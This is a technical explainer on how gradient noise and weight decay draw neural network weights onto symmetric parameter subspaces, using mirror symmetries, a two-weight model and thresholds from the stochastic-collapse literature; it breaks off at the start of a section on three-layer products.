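# How gradient noise and weight decay draw neural network training toward symmetric parameter subspaces

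## Gradient descent, weight decay and parameter symmetries

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function fits a set of examples. Different settings of the weights can compute exactly the same function. In many networks, for example, reflecting the weights across a suitable flat subspace leaves the output unchanged for every input. Weights that already lie on the subspace do not move under the reflection. They usually describe a simpler network, such as one in which a unit contributes nothing or two units are identical.

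Since 2023 several researchers have argued that weight decay and minibatch noise move the weights onto symmetric parameter subspaces. If they are right, the sparse weights, low-rank matrices and redundant units of trained networks have a common cause. Their account would also matter for measures of how degenerate a trained network is, such as the local learning coefficient.

### Minibatch updates and weight decay

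The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on one example, an input x with its target y. The training loss L(θ) is the average of ℓ over the whole training set. Its gradient ∇L(θ) lists the partial derivatives, one per parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. Large training sets make a full gradient at every step too expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore draws a minibatch, a random selection of B examples, averages their gradients and takes a step:

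gₜ = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ; xᵢ, yᵢ), with the sum running over the minibatch

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(gₜ + γθₜ)

The step size η, or learning rate, sets how far the weights move. The term γθₜ is weight decay, the gradient of a penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. The update can be regrouped as (1 − ηγ)θₜ − ηgₜ, so each step multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.001, this factor is 0.9999, and a weight that receives no gradient falls to about 37% of its size in 10,000 steps.

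A weight that receives a gradient settles where weight decay balances that gradient. This point is generally not the minimum of the original loss, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proves for SGD on a one-dimensional quadratic. Adding the penalty ½γa² to the loss ½(a − c)² moves the minimum from a = c to a = c/(1 + γ). *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) instead writes the penalty as γ‖θ‖², which is twice as strong for the same γ, so a threshold from that paper doubles in the convention used here.

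Gradient noise is the difference between the minibatch gradient gₜ and the full gradient ∇L(θₜ). It averages to zero over all possible minibatches. If C is the variance of the gradient from one random example, the gradient from a minibatch of B examples has variance C/B, and a step of size η adds variance η²C/B to the weights. Covering a given stretch of training takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the accumulated variance is proportional to η/B. This is why a larger learning rate and a smaller batch have similar effects. Huang and Deng (2026) note in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that this rule assumes small steps, needs a correction when the optimiser uses momentum, and fails for large batches.

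They also stress that C varies across parameter space and is larger in some directions than in others, unlike the uniform jitter of a particle in warm water. The argument about symmetric subspaces depends on this property of the noise.

### A landscape with two weights

The smallest model in which all of this is visible has one input, one hidden unit without a nonlinearity, and one output:

f(x) = u·w·x

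The weight w carries the input to the hidden unit and u carries the result to the output. With the squared loss ½(uwx − y)² on each example, and inputs scaled so that x² averages 1, the training loss is

L(u, w) = ½(uw − s)² + a constant,

where s is the average of xy over the training set. This number is the signal, the slope that best fits the data. Take s to be positive. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, use the same model with s = 1 as their first example, and its landscape is easy to picture.

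The loss can be pictured as the height of the ground on a map, with u running east and w running north. Every point with uw = s fits the data as well as the model can, and these points form a hyperbola with two branches. The branches are the level floors of two valleys, one in the north-east and one in the south-west, each bending to run alongside the axes far from the centre. Between the valleys, at the origin, is a mountain pass s²/2 above their floors. From the pass, the ground falls towards the north-east and south-west and rises towards the north-west and south-east.

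The valley floor and the pass both consist of critical points, where the gradient is zero. A critical point is a local minimum if no nearby point is lower, and a saddle if there are both lower and higher points arbitrarily close to it. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, usually distinguish the two. They are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where it curves up and negative where it curves down. If all are positive, the point is a minimum, and if both signs occur, it is a saddle. For the two-weight model, the Hessian has w² and u² on the diagonal and 2uw − s in the other two entries. At the origin, the diagonal entries are 0 and the others are −s, so the eigenvalues are −s in the direction (1, 1) and +s in the direction (1, −1). These have opposite signs, so the origin, which is the pass, is a saddle. On the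 valley floor, one eigenvalue is u² + w², the curvature across the valley, and the other is 0 because the loss is constant along the floor.

The saddle point at the origin can also occur in nonlinear models. Ziyin computes the Hessian at zero weights for a tanh network with one input, one output and any number of hidden units. It splits into separate two-by-two blocks, one per hidden unit, which have exactly the form just described because tanh(z) is close to z when z is small.

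Gradient noise also appears in the same model. Suppose two examples have x = 1, with targets 3 and −1, so that s = 1. At u = w = 1 the loss is at its minimum and the full gradient is zero, but the first example alone has gradient −2 for each weight and the second has +2. A step on a single example therefore moves both weights by 2η, up for the first and down for the second. At the origin, which is a saddle, there is no noise because both examples have zero gradient: the derivative for u contains the factor w, and the derivative for w contains the factor u.

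If both targets were 1, the model would fit every example perfectly and the noise would vanish along the entire hyperbola. *Learning the identity* (2026), a study of which of several equivalent factorisations SGD reaches, adds random errors to the targets so that the stochastic gradients stay nonzero at the exact solution.

### Four symmetries of the weights

A parameter symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the network's output, or at least its loss, the same on all data. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the many symmetries that follow from common architectures. Four of them recur in work on symmetric subspaces. In the formulas, a hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weights u contributes u·σ(w·x) to the next layer, where σ is the activation function.

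- Sign flip. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all weights into and out of a tanh unit changes nothing: (−u)·tanh(−w·x) = u·tanh(w·x).
- Exchange. Two units in the same layer can trade places, weights and all: u₁σ(w₁·x) + u₂σ(w₂·x) = u₂σ(w₂·x) + u₁σ(w₁·x).
- Rescaling. The activation ReLU(z), which is z for positive z and 0 otherwise, lets a positive factor c pass from one side of a unit to the other: (u/c)·ReLU(c·w·x) = u·ReLU(w·x). For a plain product, (u/c)(cw) = uw holds for every nonzero c, including negative ones.
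- Rotation. Where two weight matrices enter only through their product, a rotation R and its transpose Rᵀ cancel between them: (UR)(RᵀW) = UW. The query and key matrices in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have this freedom.

The sign flip and the exchange are discrete symmetries. They produce separate copies of a network, and these symmetries alone don't connect the copies by a continuous path of equivalent networks. For generic weights, a layer of ten tanh units has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings. Under known conditions, the sign flip and the exchange are the only symmetries of tanh networks, but ReLU networks can have further hidden ones.

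Rescaling and rotation are continuous symmetries. Varying c or R gradually traces out an orbit, a connected set of parameter settings that all compute the same function. The hyperbola uw = s consists of two such sets. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the valley floor because the loss is constant along an orbit.

Flips, exchanges and rotations keep ‖θ‖² the same, so weight decay does not affect them, but rescaling changes it. With s = 1, the points (1, 1) and (4, ¼) give the same function, while u² + w² is 2 at the first and just over 16 at the second. The penalty therefore pulls the weights along the hyperbola uw = s towards the points nearest the origin, u = w = ±√s. Portilheiro and colleagues show that under uniform random noise, with no penalty, the weights wander out along the hyperbola indefinitely.

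Continuous symmetries often contain reflections. The scalar product uw is unchanged by the swap (u, w) → (w, u), which reflects the weight plane across the line u = w, and by (u, w) → (−w, −u), which reflects it across the line u = −w. These lines are the symmetric subspaces of the two-weight model. The line u = w crosses each valley at its point nearest the origin. The line u = −w never meets a valley, and the loss along it is lowest at the origin, the saddle point between the valleys. The origin lies on both lines, and there both weights are zero, so the model has lost its only unit. Ziyin argues that a continuous symmetry constrains what a network learns only because it contains reflections of this kind.

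### Why training would end at a simpler point

The training loss does not favor these lines. Under full-batch gradient descent with very small steps, u² − w² stays constant, and the weights follow hyperbolic paths that cross the contours of the loss at right angles, as *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026) describes. The starting point therefore determines where on the valley floor a run ends. With s = 1, a run that begins with u² − w² = 3 and both weights positive ends near (1.82, 0.55). The balanced point (1, 1) is one of infinitely many equally good solutions. The origin is not a solution, since the model outputs zero there for every input.

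The claim at issue is that a mirror symmetry, a reflection of the weights that leaves the loss on every example unchanged, can make training end at (1, 1) or even at the origin. With such a symmetry, weight decay of finite strength can make a symmetric point the best one available. Normally, weight decay should shrink weights without making them zero, since the shifted minimum c/(1 + γ) above reaches zero only for infinite γ. Noise that vanishes on the symmetric subspace can also hold the weights there, even at a saddle and even without weight decay. This is surprising because random displacements should speed up the escape from a saddle, since any displacement towards the north-east or south-west puts the weights on a downhill slope.

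The special points were known long before. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, published in a journal in 2000, studied how adding a hidden unit to a small network affects a critical point. If the new unit copies an existing one and the two split the original outgoing weight between them, the result is also a critical point, however they split it. A critical point of the small network therefore becomes a line of critical points in the larger one, and under certain conditions part of the line consists of local minima and the rest of saddles.

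Fukumizu and Amari used this to explain plateaus, long stretches of training in which the error hardly falls. In their simulation with three hidden units, the error stayed nearly flat for about 50,000 passes through the data and then dropped suddenly. In their account, the randomness of updating on one example at a time makes the weights wander along the line until they reach the saddles and escape. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) later reviewed how such singular regions slow learning and invalidate standard statistical criteria for choosing between models.

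In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) argued that minibatch noise can attract SGD to the parameters of a smaller network, and they gave the phenomenon its name. They credit earlier work by Ziyin and others with observing that SGD can converge to a saddle or even a local maximum. Ziyin's paper on symmetry, first posted a few months after theirs and published in 2024, treated sign flips, exchanges, rescalings and rotations as forms of mirror symmetry and added weight decay as a second cause of collapse. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) uses the sets that Chen and colleagues defined, and their collapse threshold, to study how networks change during training.

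## Mirror symmetries and the subspaces gradient descent cannot leave

A projection matrix P splits the parameters θ into two perpendicular parts, Pθ and (I − P)θ. The matrix I − 2P reverses the sign of Pθ and keeps the rest, so it reflects θ across the flat subspace where Pθ = 0. A model has a mirror symmetry if the reflection never changes the loss:

ℓ((I − 2P)θ; x, y) = ℓ(θ; x, y) for all θ and for every example (x, y)

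Ziyin uses this definition. The symmetric subspace is the set of points where Pθ = 0. If P = nnᵀ for a single unit vector n, the reflection reverses only the component of θ along n, and the symmetric subspace has one dimension fewer than the whole space. In the two-weight model, n = (1, −1)/√2 gives the reflection across the line u = w.

When P has rank greater than one, the reflection reverses several perpendicular components together, and reversing only some of them may change the loss. In the tanh unit u·tanh(wx), for example, both weights must change sign to keep the output the same, so P is the identity. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, also allow reflections about a centre other than zero, but note that in common networks the centre is almost always zero. Reflections about zero preserve ‖θ‖², so adding weight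 decay does not break the loss's symmetry.

### Why no minibatch pushes the weights out

Take a point θ on the symmetric subspace and a unit vector n perpendicular to it, so that Pθ = 0 and Pn = n. Moving a distance s along n leads to θ + sn, and the reflection turns this point into θ − sn. The symmetry therefore gives, for every s,

ℓ(θ + sn; x, y) = ℓ(θ − sn; x, y)

The loss on this example is an even function of s, and a smooth even function has zero slope at s = 0. The same holds for every perpendicular direction, so P∇ℓ(θ; x, y) = 0. In other words, the gradient of each single example is tangent to the subspace. A minibatch gradient gₜ is an average of such gradients and is tangent too. Applying P to the SGD update gives

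Pθₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηγ)Pθₜ − ηPgₜ = 0

The weights stay on the subspace for any step size, batch size and weight decay, because the subspace is flat and a tangent step of any length remains inside it. By contrast, the level curves of u² − w² in the two-weight model bend, so finite steps make the weights drift off them, except on the lines u = w and u = −w.

Chen and colleagues call a set invariant if SGD that starts in it stays there with probability one, for every batch size, step size and sequence of minibatches. Their update has no weight decay, so a single point with zero loss on every example is also invariant. With weight decay, such a point is invariant only if all its weights are zero, whereas a symmetric subspace through the origin remains invariant.

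Ziyin, Xu and Chuang prove that a network trained by SGD from a point on the symmetric subspace computes, at every step, the same function as some model with rank(P) fewer parameters. They also trained two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, starting with a fraction of the hidden units identical. Training stalled under both SGD and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step, and the loss depended on how many units had started out distinct.

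### Every example, not only the average

An average loss can be symmetric even when the losses on single examples are not. The model f(x) = θx, trained on two examples with x = 1 and targets 1 and −1, has average loss ½θ² + ½, which does not change when θ becomes −θ. Full-batch gradient descent that starts at θ = 0 stays there, but the two examples have gradients −1 and +1 there, so a step on either one moves the weight by η.

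The line of critical points that Fukumizu and Amari found by splitting a unit in two shows the same difference in a network. The full gradient is zero along the whole line, but on a single example the gradient for each copy of the incoming weights is proportional to that copy's outgoing weight, by the same factor for both. A minibatch therefore moves the copies apart unless the split is equal, and only the equal split lies on the exchange mirror. Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, describe the other splits as a local symmetry, which holds only where the units already share their incoming weights.

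Dropout also breaks the exchange symmetry at each step, because it switches off a random selection of units, although the average over all selections keeps the symmetry. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) explains that two copies of a unit can be active at different times and then receive different updates. The same study extends the notion of duplicates to blocks of units that share activations and backward signals but do not have strictly identical weights. Dropout does not bring back a unit whose weights are all zero, because switching that unit off or on changes nothing.

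### The mirrors in a network

On the symmetric subspace of a tanh unit's sign flip, the unit's incoming weights w, outgoing weights u and bias are all zero, so the unit contributes nothing to the network's output. Both w and u must be zero for the unit to stay that way, because the gradient for u contains the factor σ(w·x) and the gradient for w contains the factor u. If u = 0 but w is not, u still receives a gradient and the unit starts contributing again.

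For the exchange of two units, let θₐ and θ_b be the lists of all weights belonging to each. The projection is

P(θₐ, θ_b) = ((θₐ − θ_b)/2, (θ_b − θₐ)/2)

The difference θₐ − θ_b is zero when the two units are duplicates. Duplicate units need not have small weights. Ziyin gives the example of (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² with weight decay, whose minimum always has w₁ = w₂ ≠ 0. Two duplicates with incoming weights w and outgoing weights u compute the same function as one unit with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights 2u.

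Rescaling a plain product by c = −1 flips the sign of both factors, so P is the identity on them and the symmetric subspace is u = w = 0. When u and w are single numbers, this is the same as reflecting across u = w and then across u = −w. A ReLU unit allows only positive c, and the only positive c that preserves length is c = 1, which changes nothing, so its rescaling symmetry contains no reflection of this kind.

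The rotation symmetry holds for every orthogonal matrix R, including the reflection R = I − 2nnᵀ, where n is a unit vector in the hidden layer. Each direction n gives such a reflection, so there are infinitely many. The reflection reverses the signs of Un and nᵀW, so its symmetric subspace consists of the matrices with Un = 0 and nᵀW = 0. In this subspace, nothing passes through the hidden layer along n, and the product UW loses one direction that SGD cannot restore. If only nᵀW is zero, the gradient for W still has a component along n, proportional to Un, so the direction can recover.

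For the discrete mirrors, Chen and colleagues count one sign set for each hidden unit, where that unit vanishes, and one exchange set for each pair of units within a layer. A fully connected network of depth m with k units in each of its m − 1 hidden layers has (m − 1)k sign sets and (m − 1)k(k − 1)/2 exchange sets, or 2,048 and 523,264 when m = 5 and k = 512. A unit between two layers of this width has 512 incoming weights, a bias and 512 outgoing weights, so its sign set has 1,025 fewer dimensions than the full space. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of landing exactly on one. An odd activation such as tanh adds another set for each pair, in which the two units have opposite weights and so make the same contribution. The sets intersect, since several units can vanish or coincide at once.

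A mirror that has one dimension fewer than the parameter space divides that space in two. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, cannot cross such a mirror. This is harmless in an ordinary network because the two halves contain the same functions. Xie and Smidt study networks whose weights obey extra constraints that build a symmetry of the data into the model. In these networks the two halves can contain different functions, and Xie and Smidt prove that under certain conditions a second minimum must exist, which can be worse than the first. Gradient descent with finite steps can cross the mirror. In the two-weight model, a step on one example multiplies u − w by 1 + ηx(uwx − y). If this factor is negative, the weights jump over the line u = w.

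A reflection symmetry is sufficient to create a subspace that SGD cannot leave, but it is not necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that SGD stays in the set of fixed points of any symmetric or orthogonal matrix Q that preserves the loss on each example. The chain rule gives ∇ℓ(θ) = Qᵀ∇ℓ(Qθ), so at a point where Qθ = θ we have Q∇ℓ = ∇ℓ, and the gradient also lies in the fixed set. If each example's loss on a plane is unchanged by rotations of 120 degrees, SGD that starts at the centre stays there, even if the loss has no mirror symmetry. Ziyin's statement that constraints arise only from reflections is therefore too strong in general, though it fits the four common symmetries.

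### Curvature and information at a symmetric point

The second derivatives split as well. Let θ lie on the symmetric subspace, let m be a direction along it and n a direction across it. Since the reflection reverses n and keeps m,

ℓ(θ + sn + tm; x, y) = ℓ(θ − sn + tm; x, y)

Differentiating once in s and once in t at s = t = 0 gives mᵀHn = −mᵀHn for the Hessian H of this example, so mᵀHn = 0. The Hessian therefore consists of two blocks, one for directions along the subspace and one for directions across it. The entries in the blocks differ between examples, but the division into blocks is the same for every example.

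If P has rank one, n is an eigenvector of every example's Hessian. Its eigenvalue is the transverse curvature ξ(x), and near the subspace

ℓ(θ + sn; x, y) ≈ ℓ(θ; x, y) + ½ξ(x)s²

The loss's expansion in s, the distance from the mirror, has no odd powers, so for small s the gradient perpendicular to the mirror is approximately ξ(x)s. The gradient and its noise therefore both shrink in proportion to s.

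The two-weight model shows how much ξ(x) can vary between examples. On the line u = w = a, the curvature across the line is xy − a²x². For the two earlier examples, x = 1 with targets 3 and −1, the curvatures at the balanced solution a = 1 are 2 and −2. Their average is zero because the direction across the line runs along the valley floor at this point. The full loss is flat in that direction, but each example's loss has a slope as soon as the weights leave the line.

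Ziyin connects the blocks to measurements of trained networks, in which others have found that smaller blocks approximate the Hessian well and that its eigenvalues have gaps. This agreement is suggestive at best. The theorem implies that the Hessian has blocks at a symmetric point, but finding blocks does not show that the network has reached one.

The Fisher information matrix, which measures how well data can distinguish nearby parameters, is also singular at symmetric points. For a network that outputs probabilities, let the loss ℓ be the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the target. The matrix is then the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over inputs and over targets sampled from the network's own output. At a symmetric point, P∇ℓ = 0 for every input and target, so the matrix has a zero eigenvalue for each independent direction across the mirror. A single pair of duplicates in the network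 of width 512 produces 1,025 zero eigenvalues. The covariance of the gradient noise has the same null directions, for the same reason.

A null direction of the Fisher information need not be a flat direction of the loss. At the origin of the two-weight model, every example has zero gradient, so with Gaussian errors the Fisher information is zero in all directions. But the origin is a saddle, and the loss changes at second order around it.

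### Activations, residual connections and dead units

Most activations in current use, such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, are not odd, so flipping the signs of a unit's weights changes its output. Chen and colleagues show that an approximate symmetry is enough to keep gradient descent in the subspace, provided the difference between the loss at θ and at its reflection shrinks faster than the distance d from θ to the subspace. If σ(0) = 0, both factors of a unit's output u·σ(w·x) go to zero as the unit's weights do. For the usual activations, the output is then at most of order d², and so is the change in loss from the flip. The result covers GELU, ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU and Swish. It does not cover the logistic sigmoid, which is ½ at zero, so the outgoing weights of a zeroed sigmoid unit still receive a gradient. The exchange symmetry is exact for every activation.

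When the mirror symmetry is only approximate, gradient descent still cannot leave the subspace, but the loss may curve differently on its two sides. For GELU, the flip changes the unit's output by about 0.8·u(w·x)², which is third order in d, so the second derivatives keep their mirror structure. For ReLU, the change is u|w·x|, which is second order. With one input x > 0, moving from the origin along (u, w) = (1, 1) switches the unit on, while moving the opposite way leaves it off. The loss can therefore curve on one side and be flat on the other, so a single number ξ(x) no longer describes the curvature. Chen and colleagues used GELU instead of ReLU in their deep networks for a different reason: the extra symmetry of ReLU might enlarge the invariant sets.

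Residual connections, which add the activations of an earlier layer to those of a later one, make the conditions stricter. Zeroing the weights into a unit in the later layer does not make its activation zero, because the connection still adds the earlier activation. The weights into and out of the matching unit in the earlier layer must be zero too. Likewise, duplicate units must match in both layers. Chen and colleagues suspect that this explains why the fraction of distinct units in their ResNet-18, a convolutional network with such connections, oscillated from layer to layer.

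Adding a fixed identity matrix to each factor of a matrix product keeps the mirrors but moves their symmetric subspaces away from zero weights. The model (I + U)(I + W)x is an ordinary product in the variables I + U and I + W, and SGD without weight decay takes the same steps in either description. The symmetric subspaces now lie at (I + U)n = 0 and nᵀ(I + W) = 0. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang prove that shifting the parameters removes no reflection symmetry, although Ziyin describes this change as removing the rotation symmetry. In Ziyin's experiment without weight decay, the residual model stayed at full rank while the ordinary product lost rank, and that difference must come from where training started.

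A ReLU unit can also stop learning without a mirror symmetry. If w·x + b is negative on every training input, the unit is dead. Its output and the slope of its activation are both zero, so its weights receive no gradient. This can happen even when the weights are large. Small changes to w and b leave the unit dead, so the dead states fill a region of full dimension, unlike the subspace of vanished units. In deeper layers, training can leave this region, because updates to earlier layers change the unit's inputs and can revive it. Weight decay gradually turns a dead first-layer unit into a vanished one if it shrinks w and b by the same factor, since w·x + b then keeps its sign.

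### Momentum, Adam and added noise

Momentum steps along a running sum of past gradients. If this sum has a component perpendicular to the symmetric subspace, the weights can reach the subspace and pass through it. Weights on the subspace stay there if and only if the running sum is tangent to it.

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. A vanished unit still stays at zero once its running averages are zero, and duplicate units stay identical if they have the same gradient history. Units that became identical only recently have different histories, which can separate them again.

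Adam can more easily leave the subspaces that come from rotation symmetry, because the direction n generally mixes several weights. Suppose W has two rows, r₁ and r₂, with 3r₁ = 4r₂, so that nᵀW = 0 for n = (3, −4)/5. If Un = 0 as well, the two rows of the gradient obey the same relation. But Adam's first step has nearly the same size for every weight, so both rows move by the same amount and 3r₁ = 4r₂ no longer holds. Adam therefore leaves a subspace that SGD cannot leave, although it may still keep the weights near a low-rank matrix.

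Noise added directly to the gradient has a component perpendicular to every mirror, so training can leave the symmetric subspaces immediately. Ziyin proposes it as a remedy for this reason. Noise added to the targets y does not let training leave, because the symmetry holds for every y.

### Invariant sets can repel

The tangency proof covers only weights that are exactly on the subspace, not weights that start nearby. In the two-weight model with x² = 1, signal 1, step size 0.1 and no weight decay, full-batch descent that starts at the origin stays there. Near the origin, each step multiplies u + w by about 1.1 and u − w by about 0.9. A run that starts at u = w = 0.001 passes 0.1 after about 49 steps. The line u = −w, where u + w is zero, is therefore invariant but repels nearby weights. The line u = w is also invariant, and it attracts weights near the origin.

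Chen and colleagues call a set attractive if, for any distance ε > 0 and any probability ρ > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that a run starting within δ of the set has at most probability ρ of ever getting ε away. This definition requires the run to stay near the set but not to approach it, so some sets meet it trivially. In a classifier with a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities, adding the same number to all scores doesn't change the output. Without weight decay, the sum of the weights from one hidden unit to all classes therefore never changes, and each value of the sum defines an invariant set. The weights stay at a fixed distance from each of these sets. With weight decay, the sum is multiplied by 1 − ηγ at each step, and the set with sum zero becomes attractive in the stronger sense that the weights approach it.

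Noise can also affect where training ends up under a mirror symmetry. Chen and colleagues simulated gradient descent with noise proportional to θ on the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², where μ > 0. This loss has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero, the fixed point of the symmetry θ → −θ. The runs stayed around the two minima when the noise was weak but went to zero when it was strong enough.

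## How strong weight decay must be to favour a symmetric subspace

A finite amount of weight decay can make an invariant subspace attract nearby weights that it would otherwise repel. The argument depends on two premises, about the length of the parameter vector and the shape of the loss near the subspace.

Let θ be a point at distance d from the symmetric subspace, and let θ₀ = (I − P)θ be the nearest point on the subspace. The difference θ − θ₀ is perpendicular to θ₀, so ‖θ‖² = ‖θ₀‖² + d². Moving from θ to θ₀ therefore shortens the parameter vector and lowers the weight decay penalty by ½γd². This holds because the subspace passes through zero, the point towards which weight decay pulls. Ziyin and colleagues deliberately remove this condition by adding a fixed random vector to the weights inside the loss but not inside the penalty. The loss's symmetric subspace then generally no longer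 passes through zero, and the gradient at a symmetric point generally has a component that pushes the weights off the subspace.

The other premise is that the loss is even in d. Close to the mirror it changes by about ½ξ̄d², where ξ̄ is the transverse curvature averaged over the training set. Adding the penalty gives

L(θ) + (γ/2)‖θ‖² ≈ a constant + ½(ξ̄ + γ)d²

If ξ̄ is negative, the loss falls as the weights move away from the symmetric subspace, but the loss plus the weight decay penalty rises if γ > −ξ̄. Ziyin gives −ξ̄ as the critical weight decay for full-batch gradient descent. Minibatch noise also pulls the weights toward the subspace. When the reflection reverses several directions at once, γ must exceed the magnitude of the most negative curvature among them.

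Without a symmetry, the loss would also have a nonzero slope b at d = 0. The minimum of the loss plus weight decay would then lie at d = −b/(ξ̄ + γ), which is off the mirror for every finite γ.

### The two-weight model with weight decay

The model f(x) = uwx with signal s now has the objective

½(uw − s)² + (γ/2)(u² + w²)

Since u² + w² = (|u| − |w|)² + 2|uw|, the cheapest way to produce a given product v = uw is to make the two weights equal in size, and the penalty is then γ|v|. The best v therefore minimises

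½(v − s)² + γ|v|

For positive v the derivative is v − s + γ, so the minimum is at v = max(s − γ, 0), which is s − γ if γ is smaller than s and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding.

With a data slope of s = 1 and weight decay γ = 0.1, the product of the two weights is 0.9 and each weight is about 0.95. With γ = 1.2, both weights and their product are 0, although the slope that best fits the data is still 1. Ridge regression, which uses a single weight for the slope, shrinks it to s/(1 + γ), which is 0.91 for γ = 0.1 and 0.45 for γ = 1.2.

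The two mirrors of this model have different thresholds. At the solution u = w = √(s − γ), the loss has average curvature γ across the line u = w, and the penalty adds another γ. The sum is positive, so even a tiny γ selects the balanced point on the valley floor. At the origin, the loss has curvature −s in the direction (1, 1), so the origin turns from a saddle into a minimum only when γ exceeds s.

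Weight decay also removes the dependence on the starting point. For very small steps, u² − w², which stays constant without weight decay, shrinks in proportion to e^(−2ηγk) after k steps. With η = γ = 0.1, it falls to 1% of its initial value in about 230 steps.

### What the general theorem guarantees

Ziyin's main theorem contains two statements about weight decay, its parts 3 and 4. Part 3 takes any point off the mirror and asserts that, for all γ above some threshold γ₀, its projection has a lower penalised loss. In the convention used here the threshold from the proof is

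γ₀ = 2[ℓ(θ₀) − ℓ(θ)]/d²

The threshold γ₀ depends on the point being projected. In the two-weight model with s = 1, the point (1, 1) projects onto the line u = −w at the origin, and γ₀ is 0.5. At γ = 0.6, the origin has a lower penalised loss than (1, 1), 0.5 against 0.6. But the best point at that γ has uw = 0.4 and a penalised loss of 0.42, so training does not collapse onto the line.

The proof of part 3 relies only on the fact that projection shortens the vector, not on the symmetry, so the statement also holds for ridge regression, where nothing collapses. For the loss ½(a − 1)², moving the weight from a to zero lowers the regularized loss once γ exceeds 2/a − 1. This threshold is 1 at a = 1, 19 at a = 0.1 and 199 at a = 0.01, and it grows without limit as a approaches zero. In the two-weight model, the threshold at u = w = a is s − a²/2, which is at most s. The mirror symmetry matters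 because it keeps the thresholds bounded near the subspace, where the reduction in loss from leaving is proportional to d² rather than d.

Part 4 is the stronger statement that, above some γ₁, every minimum of the penalised loss lies on the symmetric subspace. Ziyin assumes that the curvature of the loss is bounded below and takes γ large enough that the penalised loss curves upwards in every direction at every point. Such a function has at most one minimum. The reflection of a minimum is also a minimum, so the two must be the same point, which therefore lies on the symmetric subspace.

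This γ₁ can be far larger than necessary. The curvature of the two-weight loss has no lower bound over the whole plane, so the assumption holds only within a bounded region. At the point (2, 2) with s = 1, the curvature across the line u = w is −3, so the proof needs γ above 3 for any region that includes this point, but the true threshold is 1.

Weight decay strong enough for the guarantee to hold can also worsen the fit. If the penalised loss has a single minimum, that minimum lies on every mirror. In a tanh network, each hidden unit has its own sign flip, so all hidden units vanish together and the network's output is the same for every input. *How can physics help understand deep learning?*, a talk by Ziyin (2024), extends the result to the global minima of losses with any discrete group of symmetries, where the same objection applies. The theorem shows that a finite threshold exists,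 but checking whether the weight decay in a real training run exceeds it for a particular unit requires knowing that unit's transverse curvature ξ̄.

### Singular values and the low-rank case

When a layer multiplies two weight matrices, thresholding acts on the singular values of the product. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions, and the number of nonzero ones is the matrix's rank. Suppose training fits the product UW to a target matrix M by minimising the loss ½‖UW − M‖² plus the penalty (γ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖W‖²). Among all pairs U and W with the same product, the smallest penalty is γ times the product's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.

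If M has singular values 2, 1 and 0.3 and γ = 0.5, the best product UW has singular values 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the rank drops from three to two. If a single matrix replaced UW, weight decay would divide every singular value by 1.5, giving 1.33, 0.67 and 0.2, and the rank would remain three.

In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) derive both cases for a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated, unit-variance inputs. They also prove that, for any differentiable loss, the local minima with weight decay on the factors correspond exactly to the local minima with a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, limited to the ranks that the factors can produce. At these minima the factors are balanced (UᵀU = WWᵀ). If the weights stay bounded under gradient flow, the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially, so the pull toward low rank begins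 long before training converges. Galanti and colleagues (2023) use a different argument to bound the rank of weight matrices in a more general class of networks.

### The connection to an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The lasso, a form of linear regression with this penalty, sets many coefficients exactly to zero. This happens because the slope of |v| has magnitude one on either side of zero, however small the weight v is, so the penalty can cancel a nonzero slope of the loss and hold the weight at zero. The slope of a squared penalty vanishes at zero, so even an arbitrarily weak slope of the loss keeps a weight away from zero.

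Ziyin shows that weight decay acts like this along any mirror. If d is the distance from the mirror and z = d², the penalty (γ/2)d² becomes (γ/2)z, and the loss becomes ½ξ̄z plus higher powers of z. Both have a finite slope at z = 0, and the slopes add up to ½(γ + ξ̄). Since z cannot be negative, z = 0 is a local minimum whenever γ > −ξ̄. If the loss had a term proportional to d, its slope in z would be infinite at zero, and no finite penalty could cancel it.

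The equivalence is looser than the name suggests, because z is a squared distance in parameter space and there may be no reason to want it sparse. Its meaning is clear when the slope of the model is a product uw. On the line u = w, the squared distance to the mirror u = −w is 2uw, so a penalty linear in z is an L1 penalty on the slope. For a hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weights u, the same inequality gives the penalty γ‖u‖‖w‖, which removes whole units. For the symmetry that exchanges two units, z measures how much the units differ, and the penalty thresholds only that difference.

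### Three or more layers

A product of three weights behaves differently. Consider

½(abc − 1)² + (γ/2)(a² + b² + c²)

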